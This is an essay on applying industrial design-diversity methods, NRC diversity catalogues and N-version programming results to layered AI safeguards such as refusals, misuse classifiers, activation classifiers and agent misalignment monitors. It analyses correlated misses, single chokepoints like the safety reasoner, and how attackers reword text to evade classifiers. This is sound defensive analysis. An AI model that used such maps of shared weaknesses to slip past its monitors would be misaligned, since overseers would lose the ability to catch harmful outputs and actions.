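# Applying industrial design diversity to redundant AI safeguards

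## Redundancy, diversity and the layers around an AI model

In safety engineering, redundancy means having more than one channel for the same protective job. A channel is a path from a sensor to a protective action. In a nuclear reactor, a channel might consist of an instrument that measures the state of the core, logic that compares the reading with a limit, and a mechanism that drops the shutdown rods when the reading passes that limit. Design diversity means making the channels differ so that one design error does not disable them all. Nuclear plants, aircraft and railways rely on both. Companies that run large AI models now also put several protections around each model, and they borrow the name "defence in depth" and much of the reasoning from those older industries. How well that reasoning works for AI models depends on how often the protections fail together.

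### Why a spare copy is not enough

A spare copy protects against failures caused by wear. Relays and pumps break at times that depend mostly on each unit's own history of heat, vibration and age, so when one relay sticks, an identical spare usually still works.

Identical copies do not protect against a design error. Software does not wear out, but a program with a wrong comparison in it gives a wrong answer every time it receives certain inputs, and an identical copy gives the same wrong answer at the same moment. If a third copy is added, all three vote for the same wrong answer. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several channels fail from one shared cause. The cause can also lie outside the program, such as a flooded equipment room or a badly worded requirement.

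The industrial response is to make the channels differ. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, treats diversity as a protection against uncertainty, and observes that engineers use more of it as the uncertainty or the consequences of failure grow. A reactor's concrete containment, shutdown rods and boronated water share almost no mechanism, which makes it hard to imagine one mistake that defeats all three. Where two channels must do roughly the same job, designers can vary:

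- the teams, so that separate groups build each channel without copying one another's work;
- the specifications, so that the groups work from differently written statements of what the channel must do;
- the processors and programming languages, so that a fault in one chip or compiler stays in one channel;
- the sensing principle, so that one channel might watch temperature while another watches pressure.

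The nuclear regulator's catalogue is longer, but these four are enough to start with, though none of them is a guarantee. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple reactor protection system. The teams were experienced and the quality control was good, and when the researchers ran the programs against each other they found no coding or design faults. Every fault they found came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one program, because the programmers had read the text differently, and two appeared in two programs. Using separate teams had removed one source of common error, but the shared requirements remained another.

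### One request through a present-day stack

An AI developer's layers of safeguards have to stop harmful use of the model and, increasingly, harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship language model, describes such layers in enough detail to trace one request through them. For example, a user might ask for help troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. OpenAI gives this as an example of "dual-use" work, legitimate science that could also help someone build a weapon, and restricts it for ordinary users.

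The first layer is the account. Vetted life-sciences organisations can apply for a more permissive setting. OpenAI has also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on in higher-risk situations.

The next layer is the model's own trained refusal. Developers train a model on examples of requests it should decline or answer only in safe terms, and OpenAI adds adversarial training against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals. On OpenAI's test of severe biology prompts, Astra alone gave a safe response 99.8% of the time, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

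A two-tier misuse monitor surrounds the model. The first tier is a fast topical classifier that decides only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI runs more than one kind of topical classifier, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second tier, a slower "safety reasoner". This model is specially trained to classify responses using a written taxonomy of threats and to block those in high-risk classes.

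For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers add a further check while the model is writing its answer. They read the model's activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user and a separate check examines the content. Generation then either ends or resumes.

After the model answers, the next steps depend on the account's record. Accounts that cross set risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. OpenAI can then add monitoring, restrict capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the human reviewers are trained in the company's policies and assess flagged conversations in context.

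If the request had set an agent to work with tools, another monitor would have applied. It reads the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its actions, and can pause or end a conversation when the agent seems to be exceeding its instructions. It runs while the agent works and does not hold actions for approval, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes.

| Layer | What it reads | Learned or fixed |
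|---|---|---|
| Access tier | the user's identity and vetting | fixed eligibility rules |
| Trained refusal | the conversation | learned |
| Topical classifier | messages, and in one version activations | learned |
| Safety reasoner | messages and responses | learned, applying a written taxonomy |
| Activation classifier | the model's internal activations | learned |
| Misalignment monitor | reasoning, actions, inputs and outputs | learned |
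| Account threshold | the record of earlier flags and other signals | fixed limit on mostly learned signals |
| Human review | flagged accounts and conversations | a person applying written policy |

Some protections are fixed rules. OpenAI's list of detection tools includes blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Other protections are harder to classify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt, a text placed before every conversation, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The text is fixed, but it works only through the learned model that reads it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, classified similar borderline cases in a test stack of seven safeguards. They counted a fixed system prompt as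 not learned, but they counted a filter that only applies a threshold as learned, because the quantity it thresholds comes from the protected network. By the standard they applied to the filter, most of the rows above are learned.

The number of rows also overstates the redundancy. The two tiers of the misuse monitor do not back each other up, because a response is blocked only if both flag it. If no classifier identifies the virus question as biology, the question never reaches the safety reasoner. The second tier is there to clear harmless conversations that the first one flagged. The pause triggered by an activation classifier works the same way, since a separate check must confirm the suspicion. Account enforcement counts events that the monitors detected. That leaves roughly two protections that can each stop a harmful answer on their own, the model's refusal and the monitor, plus account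 enforcement, which is slower and depends partly on the monitor. One part of the monitor also takes its input from inside the network whose refusals it is supposed to back up.

### Missed trips and spurious trips

Protection engineers distinguish two kinds of error. In a missed trip, the protection fails to act on a real danger, as when a reactor overheats and the control rods do not drop. In a spurious trip, the protection acts when there is no danger, and the plant loses days of output. For an AI stack, a missed trip is a harmful request that gets through, and a spurious trip is a harmless request that the stack refuses or flags.

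Developers openly accept the second kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the model's release, warns that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Anthropic sells the same model weights as Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards, and Mythos 5.1, with looser ones. It set the stricter classifiers with a wide margin, which it expects to block some benign uses.

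SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, measured both errors for a whole stack. It sent Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards on, biology requests that it had sorted in advance into those a system should refuse and those it should answer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the first group and allowed 95.3% of the second, while Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. In protection terms, the missed-trip rate fell from about 34% to 17% from Sol to Astra, and the spurious-trip rate rose from 1% to nearly 5%. SecureBio noted when testing Sol that the answers that get through vary a good deal in how risky they are, so a missed trip in this test is not always serious.

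Whether a refusal counts as spurious can also depend on who is asking. Under standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involve writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a security flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for approved defenders, it completed 92%. The lower rate is the intended result for anonymous users, but a refusal is a spurious trip when the user is trying to patch their own system, and it may leave a hospital or bank vulnerable.

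Designers can trade false alarms against missed detections by setting a voting rule, which specifies how many channels must agree before the system acts, but no voting rule helps with an input that every channel misses.

### How much a second layer buys

The case for stacking safeguards usually starts with multiplying their failure probabilities. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

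Real layers lie somewhere between, and for two layers there is an exact formula. Let p₁ be the probability that the first layer misses a harmful input, p₂ the same for the second, and score each layer 1 when it misses and 0 when it does not. The correlation ρ between two such scores is, by definition, the amount by which the probability of a joint miss exceeds p₁p₂, divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Rearranged, that gives

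P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

If two layers each miss 5% of harmful inputs, the first term is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The square root is 0.0475, so ρ = 0.5 adds 2.375 percentage points, and about 2.6% of harmful inputs get past both layers.

| ρ | Both layers miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 2.9× |
| 0.25 | 1.44% | 5.8× |
| 0.5 | 2.63% | 10.5× |
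| 1 | 5% | 20× |

At ρ = 0.5 the second layer roughly halves the misses, which may well justify adding it, but multiplying the two layers' miss rates would predict a twentyfold reduction. The gap widens as the layers improve. If each layer misses only 1%, the joint miss rate would be 0.01% under independence but is about 0.5% at ρ = 0.5, roughly fifty times higher. For good layers the joint rate is close to ρ times the single-layer rate, so making each layer five times better makes the pair only about five times better.

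Five per cent is a realistic figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the Sol model on its own failed to respond safely to 5.7% of severe biology prompts, and that the misuse monitor failed to flag 5.2% of a set of difficult biology cases. OpenAI describes the two test sets separately, and each layer's failure rate on its own set gives no information about ρ, so we can't multiply the two rates to get a 0.3% miss rate for the whole stack.

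The same document allows a rough estimate of ρ inside the monitor. OpenAI reports that the monitor caught 87.7% of the biology cases from the prompt, 89.7% from the model's response, and 94.8% overall. The estimate assumes that "overall" counts a case as caught when either check catches it, and that all three figures cover the same cases. OpenAI does not state this, though the numbers are consistent with it. Independent checks would together have missed about 1.3% of cases, so the actual 5.2% implies a ρ of about 0.39. The cybersecurity figures (74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%) imply about 0.82, close to the highest value possible for that pair. High values are expected because one monitor is judging two parts of the same conversation, which is not design diversity, but they show how little a second check can add when it resembles the first.

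Alotaibi and Ahmed note two limits to the formula. First, it holds for layers that evaluate the same input in parallel, but a deployed stack runs many of its layers in sequence, and one layer can change what the next one receives. Second, ρ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, so its values do not compare well across pairs of layers. If one layer misses 5% of inputs and another misses 20%, including every input that the first one misses, the second layer adds no protection, but ρ is only 0.46.

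The miss rates also depend on the inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts in the ordinary test, but it refused only 10.3% of a set that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Any value of ρ likewise depends on the population of inputs, and an attacker will look for inputs on which both layers are weak.

ρ can fall below zero as well. In a follow-up to the three-country reactor project, Bishop and his colleagues switched individual faults on and off and measured how often pairs of them struck together. Some pairs coincided far more often than chance would predict. Others never did, because a fault in one program could only turn a 0 into a wrong 1 while its counterpart in the other program could only turn a 1 into a wrong 0, so one of the two was always right. Two layers that err in opposite directions protect each other better than independent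 ones would.

OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline measures "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is the AI counterpart of using separate teams in a reactor project, but OpenAI states only the aim and gives no measured correlation alongside it. As with a second team, specification or sensor, the test is whether the difference between the layers lowers ρ.

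## The nuclear regulator's catalogue of diversity

Reactor designers rarely have a measured ρ, because emergencies that call on two protection systems at once are too uncommon for anyone to know how often both fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, therefore uses a catalogue of the ways two channels can differ, ranked by how much each difference should help. Applicants have to use this list to argue that their channels differ enough.

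The catalogue dates from 1994, when Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NRC report NUREG/CR-6303) set out a way to check computer-based protection systems for common-cause failures. Such failures had been less of a worry with older analogue equipment, because engineers could usually assume that anything affecting every copy would be slow, like corrosion.

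### Six attributes

The catalogue has six attributes. Under each, Preckshot lists the differences in decreasing order of effect.

| Attribute | What can differ, strongest first | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | technology; approach within a technology; architecture | an analogue trip circuit beside a digital one |
| Equipment | different makers of unlike designs; one maker's unlike designs; different makers of one design; versions of one design | an Intel 80x86 processor beside a Motorola 68000 |
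| Functional | underlying mechanism; purpose, logic or means of actuation; response time | control rods beside injected boron |
| Human | company; management team; designers and programmers; testers and installers | different staff calibrating each redundant set of instruments |
| Signal | quantities sensed by different physical effects; different quantities sensed by the same effect; one quantity from a second set of sensors | neutron flux beside pressure |
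| Software | algorithms and logic; timing and order of execution; operating system; programming language | two separately designed programs that each compute when to trip |

Buying computers from different manufacturers adds little diversity by itself, because different companies often use the same chips, and two suppliers can sell the same circuit board under different labels. Preckshot calls a different processor architecture "a very powerful sort of diversity" because it forces designers to use different compilers and linkers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run. Dissimilar processors therefore guard against faults in the chip and in the tools around it, but not against a mistake in the program itself, since software is portable and both machines may run the same program.

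Programming language comes last in the software list because modern languages offer similar features and have little effect on a program's logic. The operating system ranks just above it. Sharing an operating system can undo the benefit of other differences, because two safety programs with no fault in common can still fail together through that system.

Under human diversity, Preckshot ranks differences in company and management above differences between individual programmers, because management controls resources and working culture. Preckshot also distinguishes diversity from quality. An outside firm with little experience of reactor protection will probably do things differently, but it may also make basic errors that an experienced firm would avoid.

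Diversity doesn't help if the channels depend on each other. When two different systems share a component that can disable both, the analyst has to assume that they fail together.

The catalogue gives example judgements of how much difference is enough, but no formula. A non-digital system easily counts as diverse from a digital one. Two digital systems that run on different makers' computers count if they also differ somewhat in their software, or in both function and signal. Two systems built by one developer on similar equipment would probably need different software plus either different functions or different signals.

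### Trips on unlike quantities

Signal diversity changes what a channel measures, and functional diversity changes how it responds to danger. Both go further than changing who builds a channel or what it contains.

In a boiling water reactor, the water around the fuel is full of steam bubbles. A sudden pressure pulse squeezes the bubbles, and the denser water slows more neutrons, which speeds up the nuclear reaction. A pressure sensor can detect the pulse, and a neutron detector can detect the rise in neutron flux, the flow of neutrons through the core. Either reading can shut down the reactor, so the neutron detector still protects the core if a pressure line is blocked or the software has the wrong pressure limit. Pressure and water level make a weaker pair if differential pressure sensors measure both, because one kind of sensor fault can then corrupt both readings.

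Signal diversity also helps when every instrument works but the accident does not unfold as the designers expected. Accident conditions may alter an instrument's response, or events may occur in an order that shifts the readings. Nobody can list such cases in advance, so the remedy is another way of detecting the event.

Control rods and boron are the standard example of functional diversity. Both absorb neutrons, but a jammed rod mechanism does not affect the system that injects boron into the coolant. Preckshot is sceptical of a simpler version called "aspect" diversity, in which one relay trips when its current stops and another trips when its current starts. In practice it helped less than engineers had expected, and in software a single negation can produce it.

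To find out whether the differences in a design help, the analyst assumes that a common-cause failure has happened, without estimating how likely it is, and works out what still functions. The analyst first divides the system into blocks. A block, typically a computer, is the smallest piece of equipment whose internal failures will credibly stay inside it. The analyst then assumes that one block fails, along with every identical block in the redundant channels, and that each sends out the most harmful signal it credibly could. All the other blocks work correctly on whatever they receive. The analyst repeats this for each kind of block in each accident that the plant's safety analysis covers, some 20 or 30 events, and checks each time whether something else still shuts the reactor down and cools it.

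A sample chart for a pressurised water reactor, drawn before its designers had dealt with the weaknesses, shows how diverse signals can depend on a single common element. If one group of trip computers fails, the reactor still trips on high water level in the steam generators or on high neutron flux. If the "global trip" subsystem fails, no automatic trip works, however many different quantities the sensors measure, because all the automatic trip signals pass through that subsystem. Only the operators' manual trip remains.

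### Three strategies and a score

The six attributes allow a very large number of combinations, and nobody had said which ones were sufficient. Applicants who tried to follow the method typically concluded that human diversity was the attribute they could claim with the least regulatory uncertainty. To address how much diversity is enough, engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory surveyed practice in spaceflight, aviation, chemical plants, railways and nine nuclear plants outside the United States for the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010).

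*Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007) keeps the 1994 list of diversity attributes but splits equipment into two, manufacturer and logic-processing equipment, because new designs were using programmable chips as well as ordinary computers. The resulting seven attributes have 25 criteria. The report also sorts acceptable combinations into three families by how much their basic technologies differ.

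Strategy A uses different technologies. At Sizewell in England, the main protection system runs on microprocessors and the secondary one on Laddic, a form of magnetic logic that uses no software. Strategy B uses different approaches within one technology. The main safety system at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland runs on general-purpose processors, and its backup uses field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the designer configures. Strategy C uses different architectures within one approach, such as two different microprocessor families. Outside the nuclear industry, its main users are makers of aircraft flight controls.

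A large difference in technology brings others with it. Magnetic logic cannot share a compiler or an operating system with a microprocessor, so the designer gets those differences without asking for them. The NRC calls such differences inherent, and calls the ones a designer adds on purpose intentional. Counting the entries for the three baseline strategies gives this:

| Strategy | Basic difference | Inherent criteria | Intentional criteria, including the basic difference |
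|---|---|---|---|
| A | analogue and digital | 11 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| B | processors and gate arrays | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| C | two processor architectures | 2 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The more similar the technologies, the more diversity of other kinds the designer has to add. All three strategies, even the one that pairs analogue with digital technology, require separate design companies, a different function or means of actuation, and every grade of signal diversity.

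An applicant whose mix fits none of the strategies can score it with a tool in the report's appendix. Each criterion gets a weight from its place in the 1994 ranking. If an attribute has N criteria, the one in place M gets

weight = (N − M + 1) / (1 + 2 + … + N)

The criteria within an attribute have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if there are four of them, and 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 if there are three. A different algorithm has a weight of 0.4 and a different programming language 0.1. Each attribute also has a weight, which depends on how often designers in the survey used it. The tool combines the two sets of weights into a score that a reviewer can compare with a preset threshold and with the scores of known designs.

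The numbers going into the calculation are expert judgements, so the result is less exact than it looks. The ranking is Preckshot's, and the engineers defend it on the ground that nobody revised the order in more than a decade of use. This is weak evidence, because the failures that might have exposed a wrong ranking are very rare, and the NRC acknowledges in the foreword to the same report that applicants had found the 1994 method difficult to apply.

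The attribute weights rest on an even more doubtful assumption, that designers most often use what works best. They may also use what is cheap or customary. The engineers left two NASA designs and four aviation designs out of the calculation because those relied on mature development processes instead of diversity. The remaining 14 designs and official or research positions had all chosen diversity, so they can't show how well designs work without it.

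The engineers write that the effect of diversity "cannot be quantitatively determined at present", and they cite British research that found no rigorous way to show that deliberately different systems fail independently. The NRC's later *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guide its reviewers use for digital control and protection systems, says that the scoring method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the sole basis for claiming enough diversity.

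### What the NRC accepts besides diversity

Under the policy that the NRC adopted in 1993, an applicant had to provide a diverse backup wherever a postulated common-cause failure could disable a safety function. The commissioners widened the policy in 2023, and Revision 9 of the Branch Technical Position, from May 2024, gives the staff's criteria for applying it. How much an applicant has to prove depends on what the system does. The reactor trip system needs a detailed assessment, while a chiller for the control room's air can get by with less. Besides diversity, reviewers may accept:

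- exhaustive testing, covering every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes;
- another technique with a technical case behind it, for instance a watchdog timer that does not rely on the system's software and puts the equipment into a safe state;
- for less important systems, a qualitative argument from design features, the quality of the development process and operating experience;
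- an analysis showing that the consequences stay within the plant's limits even if the failure happens;
- a risk calculation showing that the failure adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage, and less than one in ten million to that of a large early release of radioactivity.

In the simplest risk calculation, the analyst sets the probability of the common-cause failure to 1. If the failure matters to risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate, the applicant must provide a diverse means. That can be an existing system, a new one, or manual action by operators if they have enough time. Applicants also have to consider spurious actions. The NRC warns that if one cooling division starts by mistake while the displays wrongly report a full start, operators may take longer to sort out the problem than if nothing had started.

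Only the simplest layers of AI safeguards can be tested exhaustively. A permission check that depends on ten tools, four classes of user and two environments has 80 cases, and a developer can test them all. Nobody can test every input to a classifier that reads free text. Operating experience is a poorer guide than in a reactor, because attackers change their methods once they learn what gets blocked. The argument from consequences carries over better. An agent without credentials for a payment system does much less harm there when every classifier misses the same bad instruction.

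### The attributes applied to AI safeguards

A learned safeguard can miss a harmful request because a bug or hardware fault makes the computer run the network incorrectly. It can also miss one when the network runs correctly, because its training didn't teach it to recognise that request. The second cause is surely much more common. For instance, nothing suggests that faulty chips or code let the attacker-written prompts past GPT-5.6 Sol.

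The nuclear catalogue fits AI safeguards imperfectly, mainly because differences in hardware and programming language address execution and coding faults, while a classifier's misses come mostly from what it learned. The closest equivalent in a reactor is a flaw in the requirements, where the program does exactly what its designers specified but they specified the wrong thing. The catalogue has no attribute for such flaws because its design and software lists compare systems that meet the same requirements. Nuclear designers rely on functional and signal diversity to guard against doubtful requirements, so those are the two attributes to look for in an AI stack.

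**Equipment.** Running a guard model on another vendor's chips, or with separately written inference code (the program that runs a trained network), is the direct counterpart of using both Intel and Motorola processors. It would help against a compiler bug that garbles the scores on one kind of chip, or a crash that takes one server fleet offline. It would do almost nothing about a harmful prompt that the network has learned to treat as harmless, because every working chip computes nearly the same score from the same weights.

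The NRC's scoring tool would greatly overstate the diversity of two copies of the same guard model. Suppose a developer runs the copies on chips with different architectures from two makers, under different operating systems, with inference code in different languages. The pair could receive the top weight of 0.4 for manufacturer and again for processor architecture, plus 0.2 for operating system and 0.1 for language. Its ρ on harmful prompts would still be close to 1.

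**Software.** A learned layer's logic is in its weights, so the equivalent of using a different algorithm is training the layer differently. The obvious way is to start from another base model. Developers often make a guard model by taking a general language model and training it further on examples of allowed and forbidden text. Two guards with the same base are like two safety programs running on one operating system. If the base handles a rare language badly, both guards probably will too. Using different bases removes this shared dependence, but how much that lowers ρ depends on how much of the same text the two bases learned from.

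Using a different training set comes closest to addressing the actual cause of the misses. It should help if the new examples include attacks that the old ones lacked, but help little if the same people write similar examples under the same policy.

**Human diversity.** A guard model from another company corresponds to a separate design organisation. Preckshot's warning about inexperienced outsiders applies to it, and the formula for joint misses shows how much lower the correlation must be to make up for a weaker guard. Two layers that each miss 5%, with ρ = 0.5, together miss about 2.6%. Replacing the second with an outside guard that misses 20% improves the pair only if ρ is below about 0.19. At 0.1 the pair misses 1.9%, and at 0.25 it misses 3.2%. Outside evaluation bodies correspond to separate testers, the lowest grade of human diversity in the catalogue.

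**Design.** Pairing a rule-based permission check with a learned classifier is the closest equivalent to pairing magnetic logic with a microprocessor. If the rule forbids an agent to delete a database, no wording in the conversation will change the outcome, provided the check sits outside the model and the model cannot edit it. This is a real Strategy A, but it covers only dangers that someone can write down as a rule about actions, such as "Never send money without approval." It cannot enforce "Do not help with a dangerous virus experiment," because the help consists of sentences, and whether they are harmful depends on their meaning. For harmful text, developers mostly have Strategy B, such as a small classifier on the model's activations paired with a language model that reads the answer, and Strategy C, such as two language models of different make.

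Most layers around a chatbot have little **functional diversity** because they act in the same way, by withholding an answer. Vetting users before they get access, revoking an agent's credentials and confining an agent to an isolated machine work differently. Suspending an account corresponds to the catalogue's weakest functional difference, a slower response that acts if the trouble persists. A counterpart to boron would be a barrier that works after the first has failed completely. It may have to be outside the developer's systems, such as a laboratory supplier who refuses a suspicious order.

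Aspect diversity also has a counterpart in AI safeguards, and its value is similarly doubtful. Asking one model whether a request is harmful and then whether it is safe adds little more than a negation. A developer gains more by deciding what happens when a check gives no answer. A crashed classifier causes a spurious trip if the stack holds each reply until the classifier clears it, but a missed trip if the stack sends each reply unless the classifier flags it.

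**Signal.** Monitoring accounts rather than text is the best candidate for the top grade of signal diversity. Payment details, linked accounts and the pattern of requests over weeks are different quantities from the wording of one message, and rewording the message doesn't change them. The prompt and the response are also different quantities, but if one kind of language model reads both, they resemble pressure and water level measured by the same type of sensor. The high correlation estimated between the prompt and response checks in OpenAI's monitor is consistent with this. Two guard models reading the same prompt correspond to the lowest grade, a second set of similar sensors.

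Signal diversity is weaker in an AI stack for two reasons. First, account monitoring that mostly counts a text classifier's flags has no sensor of its own. Second, an attacker writes the text that the classifier reads and can keep changing it until the score drops. In a boiling water reactor, by contrast, a power surge always raises the neutron flux because the same physics causes both. Signals that are harder for an attacker to fake, such as a verified identity or the actions an agent carries out, are more useful than another check of the text.

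Preckshot's block exercise carries over to AI more directly than the attributes do, because it needs no weights and no estimate of ρ. For the virus question and OpenAI's stack for GPT-6 Astra, if either tier of the misuse monitor fails, the other blocks nothing by itself, but the model's own refusal remains. The safety reasoner corresponds to the global trip subsystem, since flags from the topical classifiers have no effect without it. If the refusal fails, the jailbreak that defeated it may also have disturbed the activations that one group of classifiers reads, leaving the monitors that read the text.

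The hard case is when the refusal and the reasoner fail together. Under the 1994 rules, the analyst must treat two blocks as identical, and assume they fail at the same time, unless the chance of a common failure is acceptably low. OpenAI trained the refusal and the reasoner separately, but whether they count as two blocks or one depends on how often separately built systems fail on the same inputs.

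## Separate teams, one specification: the Knight and Leveson experiment

Measuring how often separately built systems fail on the same inputs requires building many of them and counting the failures they share. John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine did this with software in the 1980s.

Knight and Leveson were testing N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had proposed in the 1970s. In this method, several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions then run on every input, and a voter takes the majority answer. Supporters based their case on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Some concluded that each version would need less testing than a single program, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from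 hobbyists. Airbus had already used a pair of separately written programs to control the wing flaps and slats on its A310.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students in senior and graduate classes write 27 programs from one specification, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and another research group had run into ambiguities when using it, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove them.

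Each student wrote a program alone in Pascal and was told not to discuss the project with the others. Each received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

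They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already gone through several million tests. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false results, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any was wrong or the program hit a run-time error. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million inputs correspond to about twenty years of operation.

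The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Independent programs also fail together now and then, so the test needs the number that chance alone would produce. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that none fails is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). With P₁ as the probability that exactly one fails, the probability that two or more fail is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Knight and Leveson do not print the expected count, but the failure rates of the individual programs imply about 127 in a million. Their test statistic is

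z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where n is the million inputs and K is the 1,255 joint failures. It gives the distance between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and the experiment gave 100.51.

Pairs of versions differed widely in how often they failed together. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all the same inputs, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed 260 times but never on the same input as any Virginia program. Before the test, an engineer could not have told from how the students had worked which backup to choose.

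### Mistakes in common

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them appeared in two or more programs. The faults unique to one program were often slips, such as using the wrong index to look up an item in a list, while the shared ones tended to be subtler.

Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this is correct, but computers round, and in borderline cases the rounded cosines gave the wrong answer. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. In another fault, more than one programmer overlooked that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and checked only one of the two cases. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37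 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

A shared mistake can therefore produce many joint failures or hardly any. Different mistakes can also produce joint failures. Knight and Leveson later reported that many of the faults behind the joint failures in their experiment looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. To learn whether two programs protect each other, an engineer has to compare the inputs on which they fail, because a list of their faults can make them look more or less independent than they are.

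### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students criticized the experiment over the next few years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Many of the objections concerned quality. The critics described a casual process with classroom programmers and said that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published for its own experiments, which had also used students. They had deliberately kept the acceptance test short because a longer one would have removed some of the faults they wanted to study. They also noted that one participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had written a program whose failures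 coincided with those of a program by a student with no professional experience.

The critics also thought the problem was too small to leave room for diversity. Its specification ran to six pages, while the one for UCLA's flight-control study ran to 64. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it stated only what the program must do. The UCLA document also prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which left its programmers fewer choices. It did so partly because a voter can compare intermediate results only if every version computes the same ones, so making versions easy to compare tends to make them alike.

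Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed and the voter could have noticed the disagreement. They replied that a system that can't give an answer has not done its job. The objection hardly applies to safeguards that either act or don't act, because layers that miss the same danger all fail in the same way, by not acting.

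Finally, the critics pointed out that only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance in UCLA's flight-control study were identical. Knight and Leveson answered that independence concerns failures rather than faults, and that the UCLA group had not reported how often its versions failed together. By then, NASA had run the relevant test on 20 programs written at four universities using a process close to UCLA's, and had also rejected independence.

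I think Knight and Leveson had the stronger statistical argument. They limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied, and wrote that N-version programming might still reach a required reliability with more versions. But the critics had a point about the size of the effect. Bishop reports that in a later flight-control experiment run under the stricter process, no faults from the specification remained after acceptance testing. Voting among three programs cut the failure rate in that experiment by a factor of about 13 on average, compared with about 4 in the NASA experiment. Knight and Leveson's programs did well by this measure, with a failure rate of 0.07% for one program and 0.004% for three voting together. A better process can reduce the number of shared faults, but none of these experiments showed that it makes the remaining failures independent.

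Such experiments can disprove independence among moderately reliable programs, but they can't establish it at the reliability that aircraft need. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, a given pair fails together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would probably produce no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent when the system was a thousand times less reliable than they believed.

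### The difficulty function

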